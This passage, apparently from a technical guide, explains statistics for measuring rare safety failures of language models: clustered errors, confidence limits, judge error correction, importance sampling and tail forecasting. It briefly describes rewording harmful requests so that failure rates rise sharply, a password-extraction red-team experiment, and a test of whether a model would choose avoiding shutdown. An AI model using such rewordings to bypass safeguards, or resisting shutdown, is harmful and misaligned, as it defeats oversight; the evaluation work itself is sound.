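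| Bias in AI judges | Item | 133 | 0.066 | 9.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, median pair of models | Subject | 859 | 0.001 | 1.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, most clustered pair | Subject | 859 | 0.036 | 31.5 |

To judge the effect of clustering, an evaluator needs the cluster size as well as the correlation, because even a tiny correlation matters in a large cluster. The values of ρ in this table can't be assumed to apply to a red-teaming set, since none of these studies measured rare safety failures. Developers rarely publish how outcomes depend on one another. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on leading models and found none that reported it.

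### Clustered standard errors

An evaluator doesn't need to know ρ to calculate a standard error that allows for clustering. The procedure is:

1. Calculate the overall failure rate.
2. For each cluster, subtract the number of failures expected at that rate from the actual number.
3. Square these differences and add them up.
4. Take the square root and divide by the total number of runs.

This agrees with Miller's formula except for a negligible adjustment. Miller describes the result as a sliding scale, which runs from about the ordinary standard error when runs within a cluster are uncorrelated to counting each cluster as a single observation when they always agree. Miller also advises reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that does the calculation from a table of individual results.

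In the example with 100,000 runs, the overall failure rate is 0.04%, so each template of 50 prompts should have 0.02 failures. The template with 30 failures contributes 29.98², or about 899, to a total of 929. The clustered standard error is

√929/100,000 = 0.030%

The ordinary standard error is 0.0063%, which is too small by a factor of 4.8. Squaring that factor gives a design effect of about 23, and solving the formula for ρ gives about 0.45.

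The expected count of 2 failures per test therefore has a standard error of about 1.5. The rate of failing templates is less uncertain in relative terms, at 0.25 per test (five in 20 tests) with a standard error of about 0.11. An evaluator who only needs the probability of any failure should work from the failing templates, because it doesn't matter whether the worst one failed 30 times or three.

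Broad clusters are the cautious choice for standard errors, though not for the clump correction. If prompts from different templates fail together because they share a topic, clustering by template makes the standard error too small. An evaluator may therefore reasonably cluster by topic for the standard error and by template for c.

### The cluster bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. To allow for clustering, an evaluator draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. The evaluator keeps every run from each drawn cluster, calculates the failure rate, and repeats the process at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of these failure rates form a 95% confidence interval. *AMEL* used 1,000 resamples of this kind, keeping all the rows for each selected item.

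Drawing individual runs instead would break up the clusters and make the interval too narrow. The bootstrap is most useful for quantities with no simple formula for the standard error, such as c or the ratio of two models' failure rates.

Both methods need many clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values of language models, compares its number of scenarios, 225, with thresholds from the econometricians Cameron and Miller. For rare failures, an evaluator also needs enough clusters that contain failures. In the example, nearly all of the standard error comes from one of the 2,000 templates. About 37% of bootstrap resamples will leave that template out, and their failure rates will be around 0.01% instead of 0.04%. If no run failed, every resample would have a failure rate of zero, and the standard error would also be zero.

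### Rewriting the same request

To test how much wording matters, Angell and colleagues asked another model, Grok-3, to rewrite each of their 313 harmful requests 25 times without trying to make it more effective. Grok-3 refused to rewrite four of them, which left 309 requests and 7,725 rewrites. The researchers then estimated the failure rate for each wording by sampling from a less safe version of the model under test and reweighting the results.

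Rewriting a request could change its failure rate by several orders of magnitude. Llama-3.1-8B failed about once in eight million runs on the original wording of a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but it failed 28% of the time on the worst of 25 rewrites. For Phi-4, the rate rose from about one in a million to 19%. Even if Llama never failed on the other 24 rewrites, its average failure rate over the 25 would be 1.1%, more than 80,000 times the rate for the original.

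These figures compare the original with the worst of 25 rewrites, so a typical rewrite changed the rate less. Picking the highest of many estimates also tends to select overestimates. To check the result, the researchers drew 100 ordinary outputs per wording for a subset of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewrites. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

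Rewrites of one request therefore give partly correlated results, because a model that has learned to refuse the request will tend to refuse many versions of it. With ρ = 0.1, 7,725 rewrites would be equivalent to about 2,270 independent runs. That number would be 309 if the rewrites of each request were copies, and 7,725 if they were all independent.

Golchin and Wetter argue that one answer is enough to judge a model on a whole group of near-duplicates. The rewriting experiment is good evidence against that, since a model can be safe on one wording and not on another. Deleting all but one version might remove the only wording that fails. *OpenSafeIntent* takes a more careful approach. It removes accidental near-duplicates, then adds four paraphrases of each ambiguous request to check whether the model's behavior is stable. An evaluator who does this should label each request's paraphrases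 as one cluster.

The labels also matter when an evaluator uses one part of the data to predict another. Angell and colleagues put a random 30% of the rewrites into an evaluation set and used it to predict the highest failure rates among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but with 25 rewrites per request, practically every request had versions in both sets, so the result shows that the method can predict failures on new wordings of requests already in the evaluation set. To test it on new requests, an evaluator would have to keep all 25 versions of each request in the same set.

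## Estimate the failure rate when failures are few or absent

The Markov bound applies to the true expected count, which depends on the true failure rate. An evaluator has only an estimate of that rate, and a bound calculated from the estimate can fail. Suppose a model fails one time in 10,000. A test of 3,000 independent runs has a 74% chance of finding no failures, which would make the estimated rate zero. The estimated expected count for a deployment of 10,000 runs would then also be zero, and so would the bound on the probability of any failure. But the true expected count is 1, and the probability of at least one failure is 63.2%.

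The remedy is to replace the estimated failure rate with an upper confidence limit. If U is a 95% upper limit on the rate, then N × U is a 95% upper limit on the expected number of failures in N further runs of the same kind and, by the Markov bound, on the probability of any failure. Whatever the true rate is, at least 95% of tests will produce a U at or above it.

### The rule of three

After a test of n independent runs with no failures, the 95% upper limit is the failure rate p at which such a clean result would have had a 5% chance:

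(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. With no failures in 3,000 runs, the limit is 0.001 (0.000998 without the approximation). For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The approximation slightly overstates the limit, but the difference matters only in small samples. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) applies the rule to a human audit of AI judges. Reviewers found that none of 25 apparent false alarms were genuine, and they found no missed errors in 31 answers that the judges had passed. The rule gives limits of 12% and about 10%, compared with exact limits of 11.3% and 9.2%.

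A test without failures is weak evidence that a deployment of the same size will have none. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the expected count in the next 3,000 could still be as high as 3, which would make the chance of at least one failure 95%. To keep the Markov bound on that chance to 5%, the deployment can have only 50 runs. In general, a 5% bound requires about 60 failure-free test runs per deployment run.

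The runs also have to be independent. If the 3,000 runs were 300 prompts repeated ten times, and repeats of the same prompt always gave the same outcome, the test had only 300 chances to find a failure and the limit is 0.01. Real repeats agree only partly, so the effective sample size is between 300 and 3,000, but a test with no failures doesn't show how strongly the repeats are correlated. The safe choice is 0.01, because the first runs on the 300 prompts are independent passes regardless of how the later runs relate to them.

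The rule of three covers one kind of failure, defined in advance. *CITE* (2026), which presents a rule for deciding when to stop sampling a model's answers, includes a limit that covers every kind of outcome not yet seen. With a 5% chance of error, it is the smallest u for which

(1 − u)ⁿ/u ≤ 0.05

After 3,000 runs, this limit is 0.0029, about three times the ordinary limit. It also stays valid if the evaluator checks the results after every run.

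### Exact limits for small counts

If a test finds x failures, the exact 95% upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer failures would have had a 5% chance. In a spreadsheet, it is BETA.INV(0.95, x + 1, n − x). For 3,000 independent runs:

| Failures found | Observed rate | 95% upper limit on the rate | Limit on the expected count in another 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0010 | 3.0 |
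| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0016 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 0.0007 | 0.0021 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 0.0010 | 0.0026 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 0.0017 | 0.0035 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 0.0033 | 0.0056 | 16.9 |

The limit is nearly five times the observed rate after one failure and 1.7 times after ten. The values in the last column barely change for larger tests, so dividing them by the number of runs gives the limit on the rate.

These limits are one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, which raises the upper limit after a clean test from 3/n to 3.7/n. Angell and colleagues give the example of ten harmful outputs in 10,000 samples, for which the two-sided interval runs from 0.00048 to 0.0018. (Their footnote prints the upper end as 0.00018, which is below the estimate itself.)

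### An uncertain rate acts like a shared cause

The evaluator needs a prior to calculate the probability that the next runs will include a failure, because a confidence limit doesn't give that probability. A prior is a distribution describing how plausible each failure rate was before the test. The simplest is the uniform prior, under which every rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible.

After n clean runs, the uniform prior becomes a Beta(1, n + 1) distribution. The calculation is then the same as for one prompt run many times, except that the unknown rate belongs to the whole test:

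P(no failure in the next m runs) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

With no failures in 10,000 runs, the expected number of failures in the next 10,000 is almost exactly 1, but the probability of at least one is only 0.50. If the evaluator knew the rate was one in 10,000, the expected number would be the same, but the probability would be 0.632.

The difference arises because all 10,000 runs share the same unknown rate. If that rate is higher than expected, several failures will probably occur, and if it is lower, there will probably be none. The clump size is therefore 2, even though the runs are independent at any given rate. Uncertainty about the rate also raises the chance of five or more failures, from 0.4% with a known rate to 3.1%.

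The Markov bound holds here, since the expected count and the probability are averages over the same distribution of rates. But both now depend on the prior. The table gives predictions for the next 10,000 runs after 10,000 clean ones:

| Prior | Expected count | Probability of any failure |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), a common default | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Every order of magnitude from one in a million to one in 100 equally plausible | 0.25 | 0.17 |
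| Even chance that the model never fails, otherwise uniform | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |

The probabilities under the first three priors differ by a factor of about three, but the probability under the last is 10,000 times lower than under the uniform prior. Ten thousand clean runs can't show which prior is right, because a model that never fails and one that fails once in a million runs would both usually pass them all. The uniform prior is hard to defend as a description of a safety-trained model, since it assigns a 50% probability to the model failing more than half the time, but it gives a more cautious estimate than the others.

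The choice of prior matters much less once a few failures have been observed. After ten failures in 10,000 runs, the expected number of failures in the next 10,000 is 11.0 under the uniform prior and 10.5 under the Jeffreys prior.

### When the judge makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the judge labels every output correctly. A judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1% wrongly flags one passing output in 1,000, which produces about 20 false failures in 20,000 runs even if the model never fails. Missed failures lower the count. If the true failure rate is 0.05% and the judge catches 80% of failures, the 20,000 runs contain ten real failures on average. The judge catches eight of them and adds about 20 false ones, for a total of about 28.

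This also happens in production. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 AI judges that the education company MagicSchool runs. Once real failures became rare, even a 1% false-positive rate produced far more false flags than real failures and overwhelmed the reviewers.

If θ is the true failure rate, s is the share of failures that the judge catches and f is its false-positive rate, then the share of outputs it flags is

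r = θs + (1 − θ)f

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (r − f)/(s − f)

In the example, this gives (0.0014 − 0.001)/(0.8 − 0.001) = 0.0005, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating prevalence with imperfect tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They use it to estimate the share of correct answers, but it also works for failures if the labels are swapped.

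One can correct the pass threshold instead of the result. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to convert a threshold for the true failure rate into one for the flagged rate. For AILuminate's 0.1% threshold, the judge in the example would flag 0.18% of outputs from a system whose true failure rate is exactly 0.1%.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of s and f, which come from outputs that people have labeled. Suppose the judge flagged one of 1,000 outputs that people labeled as passing. The estimate of f is then 0.1%, but its exact 95% interval runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%. In 20,000 runs, that interval corresponds to 0.5 to 111 false failures, so all 28 flags could be false.

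Lee and colleagues give a variance formula that includes this uncertainty. With m₀ labeled passes and m₁ labeled failures, the standard error of the corrected rate is

√[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)

With 1,000 labeled passes and 100 labeled failures, the standard error is 0.13%, more than twice the estimated failure rate of 0.05%. Over 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty in f, so further labeling should concentrate on passing outputs. Even if the evaluator knew s and f exactly, the standard error would still be 0.033%.

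The formula can also give a negative rate. If the judge had flagged only 15 outputs, the corrected rate would be −0.03%. Lee and colleagues set negative values to zero. To compute their confidence interval, they also add small amounts to each count. This adjustment is standard, but errors are so rare here that it doubles the estimated false-positive rate to 0.2%.

For an upper limit, the evaluator can ignore false positives, because θ is never more than r/s. With 28 flags in 20,000 runs, the exact 95% limit on r is 0.19%, and dividing by s = 0.8 gives a limit of 0.24% on the failure rate. The same adjustment applies to the rule of three. No flags in 3,000 runs normally gives a limit of 0.001, but the limit rises to 0.005 if the judge catches only one failure in five. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges of AI agents that handle transactions, argues for using a measured miss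 rate to correct the reported figure instead of just printing the two side by side.

When flags are rare, people can check them all. In the example, they would read 28 outputs and keep the eight real failures. To put an upper bound on the number of missed failures, they could then read a random sample of 1,000 unflagged outputs. If they found no failures, the rule of three would still give an upper bound of about 60 missed failures in the whole test.

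Such checks can also show that the judge was right. Of the 25 apparent false alarms in the *Eval-Pair Matrix* audit, 22 were real errors of a different kind from the one under study, two were labeling mistakes, and one was unclear. But the reviewers chose particular kinds of cases, so the limits from that audit don't apply to the judges' output as a whole.

The labeled outputs don't need to contain the same share of failures as the test. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased even when the two sets differ in ways that bias some other methods. However, the judge's error rates must be the same in both sets. A judge that catches 95% of crude failures in the labeled set may catch a much smaller share of subtle failures in the test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small human-labeled set with a much larger set labeled only by the judge, and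 requires some limits on how bad the judge can be.

### Importance sampling

Estimating a rate of one in 10,000 to within about 10% by direct sampling takes a million runs, because the estimate needs about 100 failures. Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are common. It works as follows:

1. Choose a proposal that fails often and can produce every output that the target model can.
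2. Draw k outputs from the proposal and judge each one.
3. Give each failing output a weight, equal to its probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal.
4. Add up the weights of the failing outputs and divide by k.

The estimate is correct on average. An output with probability P under the target and Q under the proposal appears with probability Q and contributes P/Q when it does, so its average contribution is P.

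Suppose the target fails once in 10,000 samples and the proposal fails half the time, with every failing output 5,000 times as likely under the proposal as under the target. Each failure then has a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. A set of 1,000 samples from the proposal will contain about 500 failures, so the estimate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 3% of that value. Direct sampling would need ten million samples for the same precision.

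Real proposals don't raise the probability of every failing output equally, and this can cause serious errors. Suppose the target has two kinds of failure, each with probability 0.00005. The proposal produces the first kind in half its samples but the second in only one in a million. In 99.9% of tests with 1,000 samples, the second kind never appears and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the remaining tests, one output with a weight of 50 makes the estimate about 500 times too high. The average over all tests is correct, but an evaluator who runs one test will almost certainly get an underestimate, and nothing in the results will show this. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which searches for a proposal by changing the model's parameters, also stresses that a proposal must both fail often and cover the different kinds of failure.

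### Importance sampling on safety-trained models

Angell and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that such methods are needed. Besides the two models described at the start, they tested three others in the same way. With one output per request, Llama-3.2-1B answered 16.6% of the requests harmfully, Phi-4 1.0% and Olmo-3-7B 0.3%. After 10,000 random samples per request, the shares with at least one harmful answer were 99.5%, 27.1% and 17.9%. Even after that many samples, each request on which Olmo never failed could still have a failure rate of up to 0.0003, by the rule of three.

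The researchers' proposal was a less safe version of each target model, with three adjustable settings. The first controlled how far the proposal departed from the target. The second mixed in the target's probabilities at every step, so that the proposal could produce anything the target could. The third switched the proposal back to the target after a set number of tokens (the pieces of text a model generates one at a time). After that point the two models were identical, so the weight depended only on the opening tokens. The researchers used 10% of the requests to find the settings that should give the least variable estimates, then used those settings for all the requests.

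Estimates from 1,000 weighted samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. Angell and colleagues estimate that weighted sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and report that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method did at least as well as direct sampling at estimating how often two models flattered users or made up facts, and its advantage was greatest when these failures were rare.

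The comparison on harmful requests leaves out those that never failed in 10,000 direct samples. A request with a true rate of one in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is, its measured rate will be at least ten times too high. The experiment is therefore good evidence for estimates of about one in 10,000 and above, but it can't confirm much smaller ones, such as the five in a trillion reported for Phi-4 on one request.

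An evaluator needs access to the model's weights to use this method, which rules out most outside testing of commercial models. The method also doesn't remove judge errors, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the target's outputs.

### Other ways to estimate rare failures

Several other methods also estimate failure rates too low to measure directly. Each one replaces some of the missing observations with an assumption:

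| Method | What the evaluator needs | What replaces direct observation |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Probabilities of outputs under the target and the proposal | The proposal covers all the important ways of failing |
| Weighted ensemble | Control over generation and a way to group partial outputs | Unfinished outputs already show signs of whether they will fail |
| Tilted sampling | Complete outputs and a graded score | The score rises gradually toward failure, and the sampling has run long enough |
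| Product of conditional probabilities | A graded measure of severity | Sampling is good enough at every level of severity |
| Extrapolation between models | Token probabilities from the target and a less safe version | The trend between the two models continues to the target |
| Recombined activations | The model's internal activations | Two parts of each activation vary independently |

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates failure rates by generating many outputs from the target model in parallel. At intervals, the method sorts the unfinished outputs into groups, copies some from groups with few members and drops some from crowded ones. It adjusts the outputs' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The final estimate is the sum of the weights of the outputs that failed. This estimate is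 unbiased for any grouping, but a bad grouping makes it useless in practice. With random groups, 91% of tests on a small story-writing model gave an estimate of zero.

The best version needed about half as many samples as direct sampling to estimate a rate of 1.24 in 100,000. Its estimate was within a few percent of the reference rate, but the reference rate comes from only about 13 failures in a million direct samples, so its standard error is about 28%.

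Liu and colleagues also tested the importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per test. Its average estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129% in three categories of harm, compared with 14%, 16% and 26% for their own method. But the failure rates were 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, high enough that direct sampling with the same budget would have had standard errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%. These results suggest that importance sampling can be inaccurate with small budgets, but they don't show which method is better for much rarer failures.

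The weighted ensemble's samples remain usable if the definition of failure gets broader. When the researchers lowered the threshold for counting a story as toxic, estimates that reused samples from the two proposal-based methods were off by about 60%, while estimates that reused the ensemble's samples were off by 1% to 14%.

Tilted sampling searches for extreme outputs by editing existing ones. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly cut an output at some point, let the model rewrite the rest, and accepted or rejected the new version by a rule that favors extreme scores. They then combined samples taken with different strengths of bias and corrected for the bias to estimate the model's own probabilities. According to the conference's lay summary, they studied outputs with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion using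 eight million generations.

Nobody can check such a number by direct sampling. Dorman and colleagues instead checked their estimates by doubling the length of their sampling chains. They found that estimates for the most extreme outputs could change substantially, though they were probably of the right order of magnitude. The experiment scored how hard a small model's stories were to read, and that score varies smoothly. For a failure that is either present or absent, an evaluator would need a substitute score that rises as outputs get closer to failing.

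*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) breaks a rare event into stages. If one output in ten reaches the first level of severity, one in ten of those reaches the next, and so on for four levels, the final probability is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. With 1,000 independent samples at each stage, or 4,000 in all, the standard error would be about 19% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need about 280,000 runs to match that. In practice the saving is smaller, because the samples at each stage are generated from those that reached the previous level and tend to resemble one another.

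Developers often have an earlier version of a model with a higher failure rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* uses the token probabilities of a model before and after safety training to estimate how rare the suppressed failures have become. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) blend the target model with a less safe version in varying proportions. They measure the failure rate where it is high enough to observe and extend the trend to the target. For example, if the rate is 10% when the target makes up 40% of the blend, 1% at 60% and 0.1% at 80%, a straight line on a logarithmic scale predicts 0.01% for the target alone.

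They tested this on Qwen 3 4B, using HarmBench prompts that had not failed in 100 runs. The method was as good as direct sampling at identifying which of these prompts would fail at least once in 100,000 runs, and it used up to 30 times fewer runs. The reduction may not be as large when estimating the prompts' failure rates. The method also beat importance sampling, but the version they used sampled directly from the less safe model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues relied on. The straight line is an observed pattern with no theory behind it, and the evaluator won't see a bend close to the target.

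### Scoring the estimates

This line of research began in 2024, when Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied a simpler problem, how often a random input would make a small model choose one particular token as its next output. They tried importance sampling over inputs. They also tried splitting the model's internal activations into two parts and recombining parts from different inputs, which gives n² combinations from n inputs. The second method assumes that the two parts are independent, just as multiplying the failure rates of three agents assumes that the agents fail independently.

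Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, revisited this problem using models of one to four layers and probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling often found no suitable input and so estimated zero. Recombining activations avoided zero estimates but tended to overestimate the probability. Their own method, which samples activations in stages, was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

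The best method depended on the scoring rule. Wu and Hilton's rule penalizes a tenfold underestimate about 4.8 times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate, and it penalizes an estimate of zero infinitely. Parulekar and Liu introduced a rule that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalize underestimates. When this rule penalized underestimates and overestimates about equally, their method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates heavily, recombining activations did best because it tends to overestimate.

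## Extend the estimate from the test set to deployment

A red-teaming set contains far more hostile prompts than ordinary traffic does, so its average failure rate is not the rate users will see. To correct for this, an evaluator can estimate a failure rate for each type of prompt and weight it by how common that type is in deployment. If N is the number of runs in deployment,

λ = N × Σ (share of traffic × failure rate)

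where the sum covers every type of prompt.

Suppose a red-teaming set of 1,000 prompts is 90% hostile and 10% ordinary. The model fails on 1% of hostile prompts and on one ordinary prompt in 100,000, so its average failure rate on the test is 0.9%. In deployment, only one prompt in 1,000 is hostile. For 100,000 deployed prompts,

λ = 100,000 × (0.001 × 0.01 + 0.999 × 0.00001) ≈ 1 + 1 = 2

Multiplying the test's average rate by 100,000 would give 900, which is 450 times too high.

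Half of the two expected failures come from ordinary prompts, which the test barely covers. Its 100 ordinary prompts would almost certainly produce no failures, and the upper confidence limit on their failure rate would then be about 3%, or 3,000 failures in deployment. To bring that limit down to one failure, the evaluator would need about 300,000 ordinary prompts run without a failure. The estimate also depends on the share of hostile traffic. If it is 0.2% instead of 0.1%, λ rises from 2 to 3.

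The gap between failure rates on challenging prompts and in real traffic also varies by type of failure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compares OpenAI's sets of challenging prompts, which come from conversations where earlier models misbehaved, with samples of ordinary ChatGPT traffic. For sexual content, GPT-5.4 failed on 6.7% of the challenging prompts and in 110.2 of every 100,000 replies in ordinary traffic, a ratio of about 60. For graphic violence, the rates were 16.9% and 13.7 per 100,000, a ratio of about 1,200, so no single conversion factor would work for both.

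Weighting test prompts equally is also an assumption about deployment. Broadwater's figure of 1,262 failures in 100,000 queries is an average over 90 test prompts, so it describes a deployment in which users send those prompts equally often. When Broadwater repeats the calculation with broader definitions of failure, which count some non-refusals and gibberish, the ratios between models' failure rates change.

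### What happens as use grows

Each additional run adds the same amount to the expected count, as long as the mix of prompts stays the same. The probability of any failure can't grow in this way because it can't exceed 1. With a failure rate of 2 in 100,000 and independent failures:

| Deployed prompts | Expected count | Probability of any failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 0.86 |
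| 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.999999998 |

Over a million prompts, a safeguard that halved the failure rate would prevent ten failures on average, but the probability of any failure would still be 0.99995.

### Forecasting from the ten riskiest prompts

When a deployment is much larger than the test, users will probably send some prompts that are riskier than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how risky those prompts will be. They assume that the test prompts and the deployed prompts come from the same distribution, so that only the number of prompts changes. The method has five steps:

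1. Estimate the failure rate p of each of the m test prompts.
2. Convert each rate to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. Riskier prompts have higher scores.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Pair the highest with a share of 1/m, the second highest with 2/m, and so on, then fit a straight line: log(share) = aψ + b.
4. For a deployment of n prompts, find the score that the line assigns to a share of 1/n, which is ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Convert it back to a failure rate with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)). This is the forecast for the riskiest deployed prompt.
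5. To forecast the probability of any failure, draw n failure rates at random. Use the measured rates for most draws and the line for those in the riskiest 1/m of the distribution. Then multiply together the chances of passing and subtract the result from 1.

(Jones and colleagues print the formula in step 4 with log n − b, but their own equation for the line gives log n + b.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many draws follows one of three distributions. If it follows the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of draws above a high score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this case, but it remains an assumption about the model's riskiest prompts.

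Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the line assigns a failure rate of 0.0001 to one prompt in 100 and 0.001 to one in 1,000. Extending it gives:

| Share of prompts at least this risky | Score (ψ) | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.65 | 0.0056 |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.36 | 0.021 |

The first two rows come from the test and the last two are forecasts. In a deployment of 100,000 prompts, the line predicts a failure rate of about 2% for the riskiest prompt. The 100 riskiest prompts contribute about 0.3 to the expected number of failures, which gives a 26% chance of at least one failure from those prompts alone. Running each of the 1,000 test prompts once would probably have produced no failures.

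Even a perfect line doesn't give an upper bound on the risk of the riskiest prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum consider the risk level that one prompt in n exceeds on average. They point out that in a deployment of n prompts, the riskiest prompt exceeds this level with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 0.632 for large n.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. The test sets had 100 to 1,000 prompts, and the simulated deployments had 10,000 to 90,000.

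The forecasts for the riskiest prompt were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Given the average error, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. When Jones and colleagues used larger tests of 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

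The line underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. An evaluator who relied on the line would be too optimistic about a third of the time.

Most of these experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because this takes only one pass through the model. A model can word the same information in many other ways, so these probabilities understate the chance of a harmful answer. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers drew 100 to 500 outputs per prompt and checked them for a keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. But sampling at this scale can detect only fairly high failure rates, which leaves much less room for large errors.

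The method also worked for ordinary instructions. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

The forecasts of the probability of any failure had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude with 1,000 test prompts. The simulated deployments went up to 500,000 prompts, but Jones and colleagues drew them with replacement from only 100,000 prompts per substance. A deployment of 500,000 therefore contained each prompt five times on average and could not include one riskier than the worst of the original 100,000. Jones and colleagues say this slightly understates the true risk. The longest deployments also don't test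 whether the line still holds for prompts rarer than one in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues describe their largest extrapolation as three orders of magnitude. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, suggests extrapolating from a few thousand tested queries to millions. The ratio is similar, but this extrapolation relies on a part of the distribution that the experiments never reached.

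### Kinds of prompt that the test misses

Jones and colleagues noticed that their forecasts tended to be somewhat too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute this to the fitting procedure. They show that fitting a line to a few top scores produces an average forecast above the true maximum for nearly any realistic test size and deployment size, even when the tail of the distribution is perfectly straight. If very risky prompts are rarer than a straight line implies, the forecast overshoots by more. If they are more common, the two errors partly cancel.

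A forecast that is somewhat too high is usually safer than one that is too low. But the bias can't protect an evaluator when the test misses a rare, risky kind of prompt altogether. Suppose such a kind makes up 3 in 100,000 prompts. The chance that a test of 1,000 prompts contains none is

(1 − 0.00003)^1,000 = 0.97

In a deployment of 100,000 prompts, the same kind of prompt appears three times on average, with a 95% chance of appearing at least once. If the model fails on half of these prompts, they add 1.5 to the expected failure count and give a 78% chance of at least one failure. The ten highest scores in the test would almost certainly show no sign of these prompts, however well the line fits.

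Schwarzer and Niekum designed experiments to produce this problem. In one, they gave the small language model Qwen3-0.6B a password to keep secret. Most prompts were moderately good at extracting the password, but a few were much better. In an illustrative example, the line predicted that the most effective of about 2,000 prompts would have a 35% chance of extracting the password, but the true figure was 93%.

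Their solution is to train the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. In the password experiment, this training reduced the squared error of the forecast for the riskiest prompt by a factor of about 60 and also made the model much less likely to reveal the password. The experiments used small models and artificial mixtures of prompts, so they don't show how well the training would work on a leading model. Only developers can use this method, since an outside evaluator can't retrain the model.

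There is also no standard correction for the shape of the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum examined several scores on real conversations, including toxicity and reply length, and found that the tails differed greatly between scores and between test sizes.

If an evaluator already suspects that a rare kind of prompt is risky, it is best to test that kind separately. Two hundred such prompts would give a good estimate of a 50% failure rate, which the evaluator could then multiply by their share of traffic, 0.00003. Uncertainty about that share would then be the main source of error, but the evaluator can estimate it from a sample of traffic without waiting for failures.

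Finding kinds of failure that nobody suspects takes a large sample of real traffic. Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind of misbehavior would have to be for them to find it in an audit of about 700,000 conversations. They assumed that the audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times. A kind that occurs in 2.86 of every 100,000 conversations has an expected count of 20, and the chance of seeing fewer than ten is 0.5%. By the union bound, the chance of missing at least one of up to ten such kinds is at most 5%. The guarantee doesn't cover rarer kinds or those that the audit can't detect.

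### New wordings and new requests

Angell and colleagues also forecast the riskiest prompt in a deployment, using their importance sampling estimates of each prompt's failure rate. This removes the need to measure the probability of one fixed sentence. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a failure rate of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

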